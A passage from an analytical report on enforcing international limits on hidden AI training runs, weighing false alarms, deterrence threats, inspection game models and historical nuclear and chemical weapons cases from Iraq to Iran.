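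The agency might also do its job badly without anyone noticing. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) studies law enforcers whose superiors cannot observe their effort. Strict monitoring deters most offenses, so it may uncover no more of them than lax monitoring does. An agency that detects 90% of two hidden runs and one that detects 30% of six would both report 1.8 runs on average. The paper points out that enforcers prefer lax monitoring because it takes less work. Paying the agency for each violation it found would make the problem worse, since successful deterrence would cut its income and false accusations might raise it.

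Automatic penalties remove the decision to act, or at least reverse the default, as when sanctions begin unless the members vote to stop them. The military version is a trip wire. *Credible Commitments*, a lecture on deterrence, explains that the threatener sets up the wire and then leaves the next move to the opponent, with no deadline. This works well if only the opponent can trip it, but in the monitoring of hidden runs a false alarm would set off the penalty too. With the original error rates, a penalty that followed every alarm would have a 64% chance of hitting an innocent state at least once in twenty periods.

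The drafters could reduce that risk by reserving automatic penalties for the strongest evidence, as in the bell-curve example, or by choosing a penalty that is easy to reverse. They would still have to decide who can end the penalties. If a simple majority can stop the sanctions, members who think the alarm is false will stop them, and the rival can predict this as easily as before. If stopping them takes unanimity, one hostile member can keep an innocent state under sanctions. Members can also amend or abandon the treaty, so automatic penalties make backing down slower and more conspicuous but do not rule it out.

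The remaining method deals with responses so dangerous that no government would deliberately choose them. Schelling (1980) devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to "the threat that leaves something to chance". In his best-known illustration, two people are chained together at the edge of a cliff, and each wants the other to give in. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can dance near the edge, which creates a risk that both will fall, and whoever is less willing to bear that risk gives in.

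Suppose a war would harm the enforcer 50 times as much as stopping a hidden run would benefit it (*B*). The enforcer would not choose that war even if it had proof. But it might send forces toward the suspected violator's coast if this carried a 1% chance of war, because the expected harm would be only 0.5*B*. If a guilty state would abandon its run under such pressure, the move is worthwhile once the enforcer is more than 50% sure of guilt. The move would also deter a rival with *G* = 30 if war would do that rival at least 800 in damage. A 1% chance of war would then mean an expected damage of at least 8, which is what a response must threaten if it comes in time to stop the run.

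Schelling's method makes a terrible threat usable, but it does not make an alarm more likely to be correct. In the example, an enforcer that believed its threat had deterred everyone would put the probability of guilt after an alarm far below 50% and keep its forces at home. If it had committed to sending them after every alarm, false alarms would create a 1% chance of war over twenty periods even if nobody cheated. That estimate assumes that a crisis over a false alarm is no more dangerous than one over a real run. It may be more dangerous, because an innocent state has no run to shut down and so cannot end the crisis the way a guilty one can.

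## What have enforcers done with uncertain evidence?

No government is publicly known to have faced an alarm about a hidden training run. The closest precedents come from nuclear and chemical weapons, where governments have spent decades judging uncertain evidence about secret sites. The six cases below include a miss, several kinds of false alarm and at least one alarm that was very probably correct.

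| Case | Was the suspicion right? | What the enforcer did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | A miss: most of the program went unnoticed | Bombed the few sites it knew of, in a war over Kuwait |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea, 1998–99 | No | Negotiated an inspection |
| Al-Shifa, Sudan, 1998 | Disputed | Fired cruise missiles |
| Iraq, 2003 | No | Invaded |
| Syria, 2007 | Very probably | Israel bombed the site; the United States did not |
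| Iran, 2025–26 | Unresolved | Bombed nuclear sites in two campaigns |

### Iraq's hidden program before 1991

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspect its declared sites. In the 1980s it began a secret weapons program, much of it in undeclared buildings at a research center near Baghdad. In *Timeline Iraq*, Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes that the program escaped notice for a decade because inspectors checked only what a state had declared. Inspections were limited in this way because governments assumed that treaty members would keep their promises.

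American intelligence agencies did little better. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into American intelligence on Iraq, they judged in November 1990 that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, since they had detected no formal, coordinated program. After the war, inspectors found a uranium enrichment factory that put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The agencies' failure to detect a program of that size suggests that enforcers shouldn't count on whistleblowers to expose a hidden training run, although many of the Iraqi workers may not have known what they were building.

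The miss also weakened the attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American target list of January 16, 1991, contained two nuclear sites, while inspectors eventually found more than 20. A Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that one site, a centrifuge plant, escaped attack because planners had thought it was an ordinary industrial facility.

Inspectors did most of the dismantling. The ceasefire gave them unconditional access. Iraq at first hid what it could, but unannounced visits and tests for stray particles exposed most of the program. The UN Security Council had allowed 45 days for the job. By early 1994, Baute writes, no weapon-usable material remained in the country.

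### An empty tunnel in North Korea

In 1998 American officials suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the builders had removed so much soil that some observers thought the site could hold a reactor, cooled using nearby dams and a pipeline. A new reactor of this kind would have violated a 1994 agreement with the United States. Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, was skeptical. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, he argued that intelligence officials had leaked the story to influence policy and that North Koreans put all sorts of things underground. He wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

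The United States demanded a visit to the site. North Korea refused acceptable terms in November 1998, then said that the site was for storing food and that a visit would cost $300 million. The two governments reached an agreement in March 1999. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials described the food aid they were sending as purely humanitarian. But according to NTI, North Korea received 600,000 tons of food aid after the visit, worth about the $300 million it had asked for.

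Fourteen Americans visited in May 1999, measured and filmed the tunnels for two days, and found bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The State Department concluded that the site did not violate the agreement "at present", in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). A second team found nothing changed a year later. The visits established that there was no reactor, but not why North Korea had dug the tunnels. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes a spokesman who acknowledged that construction had not reached the stage at which one would expect to see equipment.

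### A soil sample in Sudan

On August 20, 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. It had not asked to inspect the factory first. An official claimed "high confidence" that Al-Shifa produced a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, according to The Independent. The only physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had collected near the factory. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the agent took the sample two months before the strike and that a laboratory did not test it for a month.

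In April 2000 President Clinton asked whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) drafted a reply, the declassified White House memo *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, which defended the strike on the basis of "incomplete, but persuasive" information. The factory seemed to belong to a Sudanese military corporation that Osama bin Laden had helped to fund, which connected the chemical to al-Qaeda. But analysts had inferred the factory's tie to the corporation partly from the soil sample, so the evidence about ownership was not independent of the chemical evidence. Clarke and McCarthy had other sources, including a former money manager for bin Laden who claimed that bin Laden had invested in the factory. They also admitted that the White House had not known at the time of the strike that the factory had changed hands.

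The owner later hired experts to test samples from 13 locations, including an intact septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site. They found no trace of the chemical or its breakdown products, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), a partisan outlet that opposed the strike. Tests done after the strike cannot rule out that the chemical was once there. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that the American sample showed only that the chemical had been present months before the attack. Testimony from a former al-Qaeda member later partly supported the claim that the group was working on chemical weapons in Khartoum, according to The New York Review of Books. This makes the suspicion more reasonable but does not show that the work took place at Al-Shifa.

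### Iraq again, 2003

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies reported with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. They also reported that it had biological weapons and probably up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. The United States threatened war, and Iraq readmitted inspectors in November. On March 7, 2003, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, though he wanted more time to be sure. The United States and its allies invaded that month. Their own search found no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones.

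The WMD Commission traces the error partly to the earlier miss. Analysts whom Iraq had fooled before 1991 started by assuming that it was hiding weapons again, and came to demand proof that it wasn't. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminum tubes, most agencies decided that they were for centrifuges, although their dimensions and material matched those of tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared in 1996. The agencies dismissed Iraq's explanation as a cover story. If an enforcer treats an explanation as a sign of guilt whether or not the explanation is true, it makes *d* equal to *a*, so the explanation should not change its estimate.

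Nearly all the agencies' information about mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. In their daily briefings to the president, repeated reports from the same source looked like confirmation. Some officials came to doubt Curveball before the war, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about these doubts as he prepared to present the American case at the UN. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the assessments.

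Baute adds that inspectors were absent from 1998 to 2002. He thinks they could easily have resolved many of the concerns that defectors' stories and satellite images raised in those years. By the time the inspectors returned, many policymakers had begun to ignore the IAEA's technical reports.

### Syria and Iran

In 2007, Israel bombed a building in Syria that it believed was a secret nuclear reactor. The United States did not join the attack. Several years later, the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The two allies could have agreed about the evidence and still chosen differently, because Israel borders Syria and had more to fear from a Syrian bomb, which could justify acting at a lower probability of guilt.

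The main dispute over Iran was about the purpose of its nuclear program rather than hidden buildings. Inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily in early 2025, and the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Iran maintained that its program was peaceful, which Baker had found hard to reconcile with its enrichment levels and its record of secret facilities. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors were due there the next day, but Israel attacked before they could visit. The United States joined in, and over 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

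President Trump declared Iran's nuclear program "obliterated". The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) notes little evidence of what Iran is now doing, because no inspector has returned to the bombed sites. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear facilities were attacked again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The heaviest fighting ended in April without an agreement.

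Some evidence suggests that the damage has lasted. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But the IAEA cannot say where the enriched uranium is, and it still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Enriched to 60%, 440.9 kilograms of uranium would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA's rule of thumb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, so Iran would have enough for about ten if it enriched the uranium further.

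On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran says inspectors may return to the damaged sites only once the war has permanently ended and the United States has met its conditions. The IAEA cannot account for the uranium, which does not prove that Iran has diverted it but leaves the United States and Israel with less information than before they attacked.

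### Do enforcers wait for near-certainty?

The United States invaded Iraq when its agencies had only moderate confidence in their judgment about Iraq's nuclear program, and it attacked Al-Shifa largely because of one soil sample. The evidence about Kumchang-ri was not clearly weaker, but the United States negotiated for months over that site. It may have done so because North Korea could have retaliated against South Korea, while Sudan had little means of retaliating. An enforcer that counts mainly the harm to itself will set a low threshold for attacking a weak state, however much a mistake would hurt the people who live there.

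Leaders may also believe their evidence is nearly conclusive when it is not. Officials claimed high confidence about Al-Shifa, and the WMD Commission faulted the intelligence agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had on Iraq. A government could sincerely promise to act only on strong evidence and still act on weak evidence that its analysts had overstated.

A state therefore can't count on the enforcer to wait for proof, whether it is considering a hidden run or is innocent. But none of the five countries under suspicion had tested a nuclear weapon at the time. The cases are much weaker evidence about whether the United States would attack a data center in China, or China one in the United States, because the enforcer would have far more to lose.

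### Do false alarms damage later credibility?

False alarms have made people more skeptical of later accusations. Charles Robb, who co-chaired the WMD Commission, said the error on Iraq had "shaken" confidence, RFE/RL reported. When American satellites spotted another suspicious tunnel in North Korea, Time's *Testing the Limits* reminded readers of the "empty hole" that inspectors had found at Kumchang-ri in 1999. North Korea has since carried out six known nuclear tests, so it would have been a mistake to ignore such warnings because of Kumchang-ri.

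This skepticism did not stop the United States from acting. It invaded Iraq less than five years after the strike on Al-Shifa, and it bombed Iran after being wrong about Iraq's weapons. An enforcer's threats can remain credible even when its accusations no longer are. Acting on weak evidence may even make a threat more believable, since it shows that the enforcer does not need much proof.

The greater harm may be to assurance. The IAEA had found undeclared nuclear activities in Iran, but Iran was admitting inspectors almost every day when the attacks began. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes. Other governments might conclude that inspections will help an enemy choose targets. They would then have less reason to accept monitoring of their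 data centers, even if they had nothing to hide.

The clearest link between two of these cases runs the other way, from the miss in Iraq before 1991 to the false alarm of 2003. The earlier calculations treat *d* and *a* as fixed, but an enforcer that had just missed a hidden run would probably treat weaker signs as alarms, which would raise both.

### Do strikes stop programs?

Air strikes can stop work at sites that the attacker has found. Israel destroyed the Syrian building, and there is no sign that Iran has rebuilt its enrichment plants. But in 1991 most of Iraq's program was not on the target list, and inspectors found and dismantled it. They could do so only because Iraq, having lost a war and still under sanctions, had to accept them.

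The strikes on Iran ended most of the monitoring that could have shown whether they had worked. Eight months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. Trump has insisted that the purpose was to prevent a nuclear weapon, which suggests that the first attack had not resolved concerns about Iran's nuclear program. The United States now offers $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. An attack on one suspected data center could similarly make the next hidden cluster harder to detect if the target responded by expelling inspectors from all its other data centers.

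### What six cases cannot show

These cases were selected for the errors they illustrate, so they cannot be used to estimate how often enforcers err. Successful deterrence leaves no incident to study, and a program that stays secret does not appear in the historical record. Officials also resolve many suspicions with little publicity. In the early 1990s, for example, IAEA inspectors visited a site in Iraq where a UN commission suspected an underground plutonium reactor. According to a UN document, they found no underground facility.

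Baker reports that, for 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear material or activity in 60 of the 132 states with its most extensive inspection agreements. Very few of those states have ever faced a threat of force. Looking only at famous crises therefore makes enforcers seem more impulsive than they usually are.

The six cases are also not independent. Iraq appears twice, the second error there grew partly out of the first, and the enforcer was always the United States, Israel or both. We also know more about what was really there in some cases than in others. The facts about Iraq are well established because the victors could search the country, but the White House and the owner of the Al-Shifa factory were still disputing the evidence years after the factory was destroyed.

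Baker's broader survey is more encouraging about monitoring. In each of three groups of nuclear agreements, the strongest widely used monitoring system has no known major failures, although states have seldom tried to evade these systems. Weaker inspections repeatedly missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on large training runs would be no harder than some tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation would be considerable, including chips that can prove how their owners have used them without revealing secrets, and a modest inspection system that states can strengthen later. His argument concerns checking compliance rather than responding to a breach. Even if he is right, enforcement would be harder for AI than in the nuclear case in several ways.

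States generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility undeclared, so finding one is strong evidence of a violation. An undeclared data center may well be innocent, because advanced chips have lawful uses in almost every country. Nuclear materials are also rare and radioactive, and they leave particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, whereas chips carry no residue of past calculations. Inspectors at Kumchang-ri could rule out a working reactor by walking through the tunnels, but they could not learn whether somebody had trained a forbidden model in a data center by walking through it.

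A model trained in a hidden run is also much easier to save from an attack than uranium. Iran may have moved its uranium before or after the strikes, but it could not duplicate it. A model is a computer file, and one with a trillion adjustable settings, each taking up one byte, fits on a pocket-sized one-terabyte drive. Once someone has made a copy, destroying the data center prevents further training there but does not eliminate the model.

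Finally, nuclear programs have been slow enough for enforcers to make mistakes and correct them. By 1991, Iraq had been working on a bomb for about a decade and still lacked the material for one. But a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 25,000 H100s would take only three months. The United States first visited Kumchang-ri six months after North Korea's refusal, which is long enough for two such runs. Iraq's program had shown by 1991 that stronger inspection rules were necessary, but states didn't agree on them until 1997. A violator with those chips could complete 24 runs in those six years.

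## Can a wrongly accused state clear itself?

The calculations so far assume that an accused state cannot answer the accusation. In practice it can let inspectors in, as North Korea eventually did at Kumchang-ri. If innocent states lose little by doing this, a refusal becomes evidence of guilt.

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 5% of them guilty, monitoring flagged 400 guilty states and 475 innocent ones. Suppose the enforcer asks every flagged state to open the suspicious site, and guilty states always refuse.

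| Share of innocent states that would open | Probability of guilt after an alarm and a refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 94% |
| 99% | 99% |

Asking an accused state to open itself to inspection is about as useful to the enforcer as a second independent alarm if 95% of innocent states would agree, but a refusal is no evidence of guilt if no innocent state would.

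Inspections also make the threat more credible. The enforcer considered earlier had no reason to act on an alarm once its threat deterred everyone. But if every innocent state accepts inspection, a refusal proves guilt however well the threat has worked, so the enforcer can act on it. The problem partly returns if even a few innocent states would refuse, because a refusal then no longer proves guilt. In the earlier equilibrium, the rival cheated 5.9% of the time and the enforcer responded to 40% of alarms. If 5% of states would refuse an inspection even when innocent, cheating would fall to about 0.3%. The other 95% would accept as long as they lost less than 40 by doing so, since 40 is their expected loss from refusing.

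### A suspect that may refuse

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) models a state that wants a nuclear bomb and an enemy that wants to stop it. The state first decides in secret whether to build one. If it doesn't, it can prove this by opening its facilities. If it refuses to open them, the enemy consults an intelligence system that returns "bomb" or "no bomb", then decides whether to attack.

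The enemy doesn't know how much openness would hurt the suspected government. A *low-cost* government would rather open up than be attacked, while a *high-cost* one would rather be attacked, perhaps because openness would humiliate it at home or reveal its weakness to its neighbors. In the paper's example, 90% of governments are high-cost, and the payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Suspect's payoff | Enemy's payoff |
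|---|---|---|
| Suspect builds, enemy does not attack | 1 | 0 |
| Suspect builds, enemy attacks | 0 | 0.7 |
| Suspect neither builds nor opens, enemy does not attack | 0.15 | 1 |
| Suspect neither builds nor opens, enemy attacks | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Suspect opens | 0.15 minus the cost of opening | 1 |

The enemy gains 0.7 by destroying a bomb and loses 0.8 by attacking a state without one, so it should attack when it is more than 53% sure the state is guilty. A government that loses little by opening up loses 0.015.

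Suppose the intelligence is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a bomb. If the enemy attacked only after "bomb" readings, a builder would escape attack 20% of the time and get 0.2 on average. A state that refused inspection but built nothing would average 0.14, so every high-cost government would build. To remove this incentive, the enemy must also attack after some "no bomb" readings.

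In equilibrium, the threatening state attacks after every "bomb" reading and after 37.5% of "no bomb" readings. A high-cost government then gets a payoff of 0.125 whether or not it builds, and 82% of high-cost governments build. A low-cost government complies and opens because doing so gives it a payoff of 0.135.

Governments with little to lose from openness never refuse, so 82% of those that refuse have a bomb. A "no bomb" reading lowers the enemy's estimate only to 53%, its threshold for attacking. The enemy can therefore attack a state that has no bomb after its own intelligence has correctly reported this. Jelnov and colleagues suggest that the 2003 invasion of Iraq arguably fits this pattern, with Saddam Hussein as a ruler who had too much to lose from openness. But American agencies had reported that he had weapons, so Iraq is a better example of an innocent refusal than of an attack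 that went against the intelligence.

The overall chance of attack in the example is 73%, mostly because so many governments refuse inspection. If only 10% of governments found inspection hard to accept, the chance would be 8%, even though the enemy would treat each refusal just as harshly. Making inspections easier to accept could therefore prevent many attacks without better intelligence.

### Better intelligence, fewer open doors

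The next table applies the formulas of Jelnov and colleagues to the same payoffs and varies the accuracy of the intelligence.

| Accuracy | Chance that the suspect builds | Do low-cost governments open? | Attacks after a "no bomb" reading | Overall chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | Yes | 73% | 78% |
| 80% | 74% | Yes | 37.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 11% | No | None | 18% |
| 95% | 6% | No | None | 9% |

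The change comes at an accuracy of about 86%. (The paper prints 82%, but its formula gives 86%.) Above that level, attacking after every "bomb" reading would be more than enough to deter, so the enemy attacks after only some of them and never after a "no bomb" reading. As in O'Neill's model, better intelligence makes the enemy more cautious.

Better intelligence sometimes increases building instead of reducing it. As accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, a "no bomb" reading becomes more reassuring, so the enemy stays willing to attack after such a reading only if there is more building. The chance of attack still falls, and the suspect is never worse off. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a suspect might even benefit from leaking information to its enemy.

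But better intelligence also gives innocent states less reason to open. At 95% accuracy, an innocent state that refuses has a 4.5% chance of being attacked. Its average loss from that risk is about 0.002, much less than the 0.015 it would lose by opening. Even governments that would lose little by opening therefore refuse, and a refusal no longer distinguishes them from other governments.

This happens because the suspect must decide whether to open up before the enemy receives its intelligence. If the enemy instead waited for a "bomb" reading and then asked for an inspection, at 95% accuracy it would attack 90% of the states that refused, so an innocent state would lose 0.045 on average by refusing. A government with little to lose from an inspection would then agree to one. For hidden training runs, this favors inspections on demand after an alarm over expecting states in general to open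 their data centers in advance.

### What would an inspection prove?

In the model, opening a facility shows for certain whether the accusation is true. Inspecting a real data center would be less conclusive, because inspectors would have to rely on records that a violator might have altered.

Suppose all 875 suspects in the first example accept an inspection that clears 98% of innocent states but also 5% of guilty ones. A state that passes then has a 4% chance of being guilty, slightly below the 5% prior, so passing roughly cancels the effect of the alarm. If a violator could fool the inspectors half the time, a state that passed would have a 30% chance of being guilty. Guilty states would then have a reason to accept inspections, and a refusal would be weaker evidence of guilt.

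The accusation must also name a place. A government accused of using a particular warehouse can open it for inspection. If the enforcer says only that 20,000 chips are missing, the government has to show where they went, which an innocent state with poor records may be unable to do.

### When openness helps an attacker

Jelnov and colleagues also assume that a state is safe from attack if it opens to inspectors. The 2025 attack on Iran came while inspectors were still visiting, which may make other governments doubt this.

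*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats this danger as the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, one state might arm and another monitors it. An agreement must reveal enough for the monitor to detect cheating, but not so much that the monitor would rather exploit the information than keep to the deal.

For example, suppose that *G* = 60, *L* = 100 and monitoring never raises a false alarm. Deterring a hidden run then requires a detection probability of at least 0.6. If inspectors could reach 0.7 before they learned enough to make an attack attractive, an agreement could set the probability anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7. If they learned that much at 0.5, no level of access would satisfy both governments.

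Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, the two states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than an arms race would, and both would save the cost of racing. Their model includes missed violations but no false alarms. A real enforcer would also need access in order to clear innocent suspects, which makes the conflict harder to avoid.

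Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed its weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which governments could count through espionage alone. Unlike Jelnov and colleagues, Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. Under either explanation, an innocent Iraq would refuse inspections, but the remedies differ. A discreet inspection might spare a ruler embarrassment, but it would not protect him if the inspectors passed what they saw to his enemies.

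The danger for AI depends on what inspectors ask to see.

| Information | How it could help clear a state | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Shows that too few chips are missing for a hidden run | Reveals how much computing power the state has and how quickly it could expand a project |
| Data center locations | Lets inspectors visit the suspicious site | Provides targets, including their power and cooling equipment |
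| Model weights, the internal settings that training produces | Let inspectors test a system or repeat part of its training | A copy gives the rival the system itself |

The locations of the largest sites are the least sensitive, because satellites can already see them. The location of a lawful but secret military data center is much more sensitive, and this is the kind of site most likely to cause a false alarm. A national total of chips is safer to reveal than a count for each building, but it can't clear a particular building. Weights are the most dangerous to share, because a state can move its chips after an inspection but can't take back a copied file.

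How much a state risks by admitting inspectors also depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier for a secretive government whose military runs the relevant facilities than for a government that has civilian companies running them and a free press reporting on them. An enforcer should therefore treat a company's refusal as stronger evidence of guilt than a military site's. If 95% of innocent companies but only half of innocent military sites would admit inspectors, the table at the start of this section gives a 94% probability of guilt after a company refuses and 63% after a military site does.

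### Inspections that reveal only whether a rule was kept

A technical remedy would be to tell the inspector only whether the state broke the rule. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers how this might work under an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set size and let the other monitor it.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, expects the conflict between assurance and secrecy to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying reveals less, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter verification, and these demands increase the fear of spying.

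In early 1963, for example, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept. Daley notes that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have required inspections.

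Better tools may not break this cycle. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that technologies such as small satellites and AI can help a state both verify an agreement and gain a military advantage. Daley applies this point to reports from data centers. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with satellite images, hiring data and power consumption. The rival could also store the reports and analyze them years later with better AI.

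His main proposal is *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. One way to do this is to use a *zero-knowledge protocol*, a cryptographic procedure for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The state might prove that no run at a data center exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP without disclosing how large the runs were or what they trained.

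Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. An inspector could ask whether a site's total was in the upper half of the possible range, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Ten questions would narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range. A safer agreement would fix the question in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask it. This risk is one reason Daley wants designers to test how much a system leaks when inspectors query it repeatedly or combine its answers with other data.

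Daley reports that recent research has measured and reduced such leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Whether this could work across a whole agreement, against a hostile government, is still conjecture. A cryptographic proof also covers only the chips connected to the system, so it could clear a declared data center but not show that the government had no secret one.

Daley also wants trusted experts to test the ways a state might cheat and publish their conclusions without revealing the methods. This would make it harder for opponents to present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is hopeless. He suggests that governments and laboratories begin joint tests before negotiating positions become fixed. The group that did comparable work for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which he considers too slow for AI.

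### What a state can do on its own

A state can also try to reassure its rivals without an agreement. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They focus on how a state would use such a system rather than on hidden runs, but a wrongly accused state faces a similar problem, because a gesture is convincing only if a state with something to hide would be less willing to make it.

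By this standard, spending money on reassurance does little. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state would pay too, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack. A state with a hidden run would also gladly donate to an international inspection fund if that kept inspectors away. A public promise is better if breaking it would damage the government's reputation, but a state that expected to dominate the world might not care about that damage.

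A state has a stronger incentive to keep its word if it leaves something valuable with a third party as a deposit, which it loses if it cheats. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of AI chips in a foreign country, where the owner could still use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them. This resembles Plan A's arrangement in Canada and Mongolia, except that one state could start it alone.

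Such a deposit could strengthen a weak threat. In an earlier example, an export suspension that would make the target lose 30 could deter only gains of up to 22.5, so it failed to deter a state with *G* = 30. If the target would also forfeit a deposit worth 20, the limit would rise to 37.5 and the threat would deter that state. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, a compliant state would lose an average of 1 from the deposit. It might accept that loss if the deposit made its rivals less likely to use force.

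Patell and Guest see several difficulties. A deposit large enough to matter today could be trivial to a country enriched by powerful AI, which might also take it back by force. Chips held abroad also provide no evidence about chips hidden at home. To show that it had no undisclosed AI systems, a state might have to let others track large amounts of computing power across its territory, which would create the dangers that Coe and Vaynman describe.

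They also propose milder measures, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, requiring Congress to be consulted before a first strike, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems are trained to follow. None of these would disprove a hidden run, but they might make a suspected one less frightening, which would reduce *B*, the enforcer's benefit from stopping a run. Halving *B* would raise the threshold for sabotage from 80% to 89%. The effect might not last, since governments change and an enforcer might expect a rival's intentions to change once the rival had the power to dominate.

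### The US–China incident channel

An accused government also needs a quick way to answer its accuser. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open their AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention neither inspections nor hidden runs. The American text set the next exchange for "by November 2026" and the Chinese text for November. China's Commerce Ministry said the two countries had already held a first dialogue during trade talks before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

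The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal with accidents and attacks, such as an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on what to pass on. This arrangement is poorly suited to hidden training runs, because the government that knows about the run is concealing it.

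The channel was still a proposal in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that before that month's summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Trump and Xi met on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A limited search found no report that the dialogue had held a separate session since September or that the channel was operating.

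A working channel could still help a wrongly accused state if the two governments agreed to use it for suspected hidden runs. A denial would be weak evidence, since a guilty government would deny the accusation too. An offer to open a named building to inspectors within days would be much stronger evidence, provided the accused government could trust them with what they saw.

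## How much time is there to respond?

A correct alarm can still come too late to stop a training run. If monitoring takes ten weeks to detect a three-month run, and the enforcer needs another four weeks to agree on a response and carry it out, the run finishes first.

How much time the enforcer has depends on which response it plans to use. An export suspension does little once the violator has all the chips it needs, which may be before the run starts. Sabotage can help until the run is complete and someone has copied the model. If the enforcer threatens to resume its own AI development, it has until its rival catches up to do so.

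### What waiting for better evidence costs

The enforcer with *H* = 9*B* did best by checking again after its first alarm, provided that the result came before the window closed. But an alarm rarely shows when a run began, so the enforcer may not know whether the result will come in time. If the window lasts 12 months and the first alarm is equally likely to come at any point in it, a second check that takes *t* months finishes in time with probability 1 − *t*/12.

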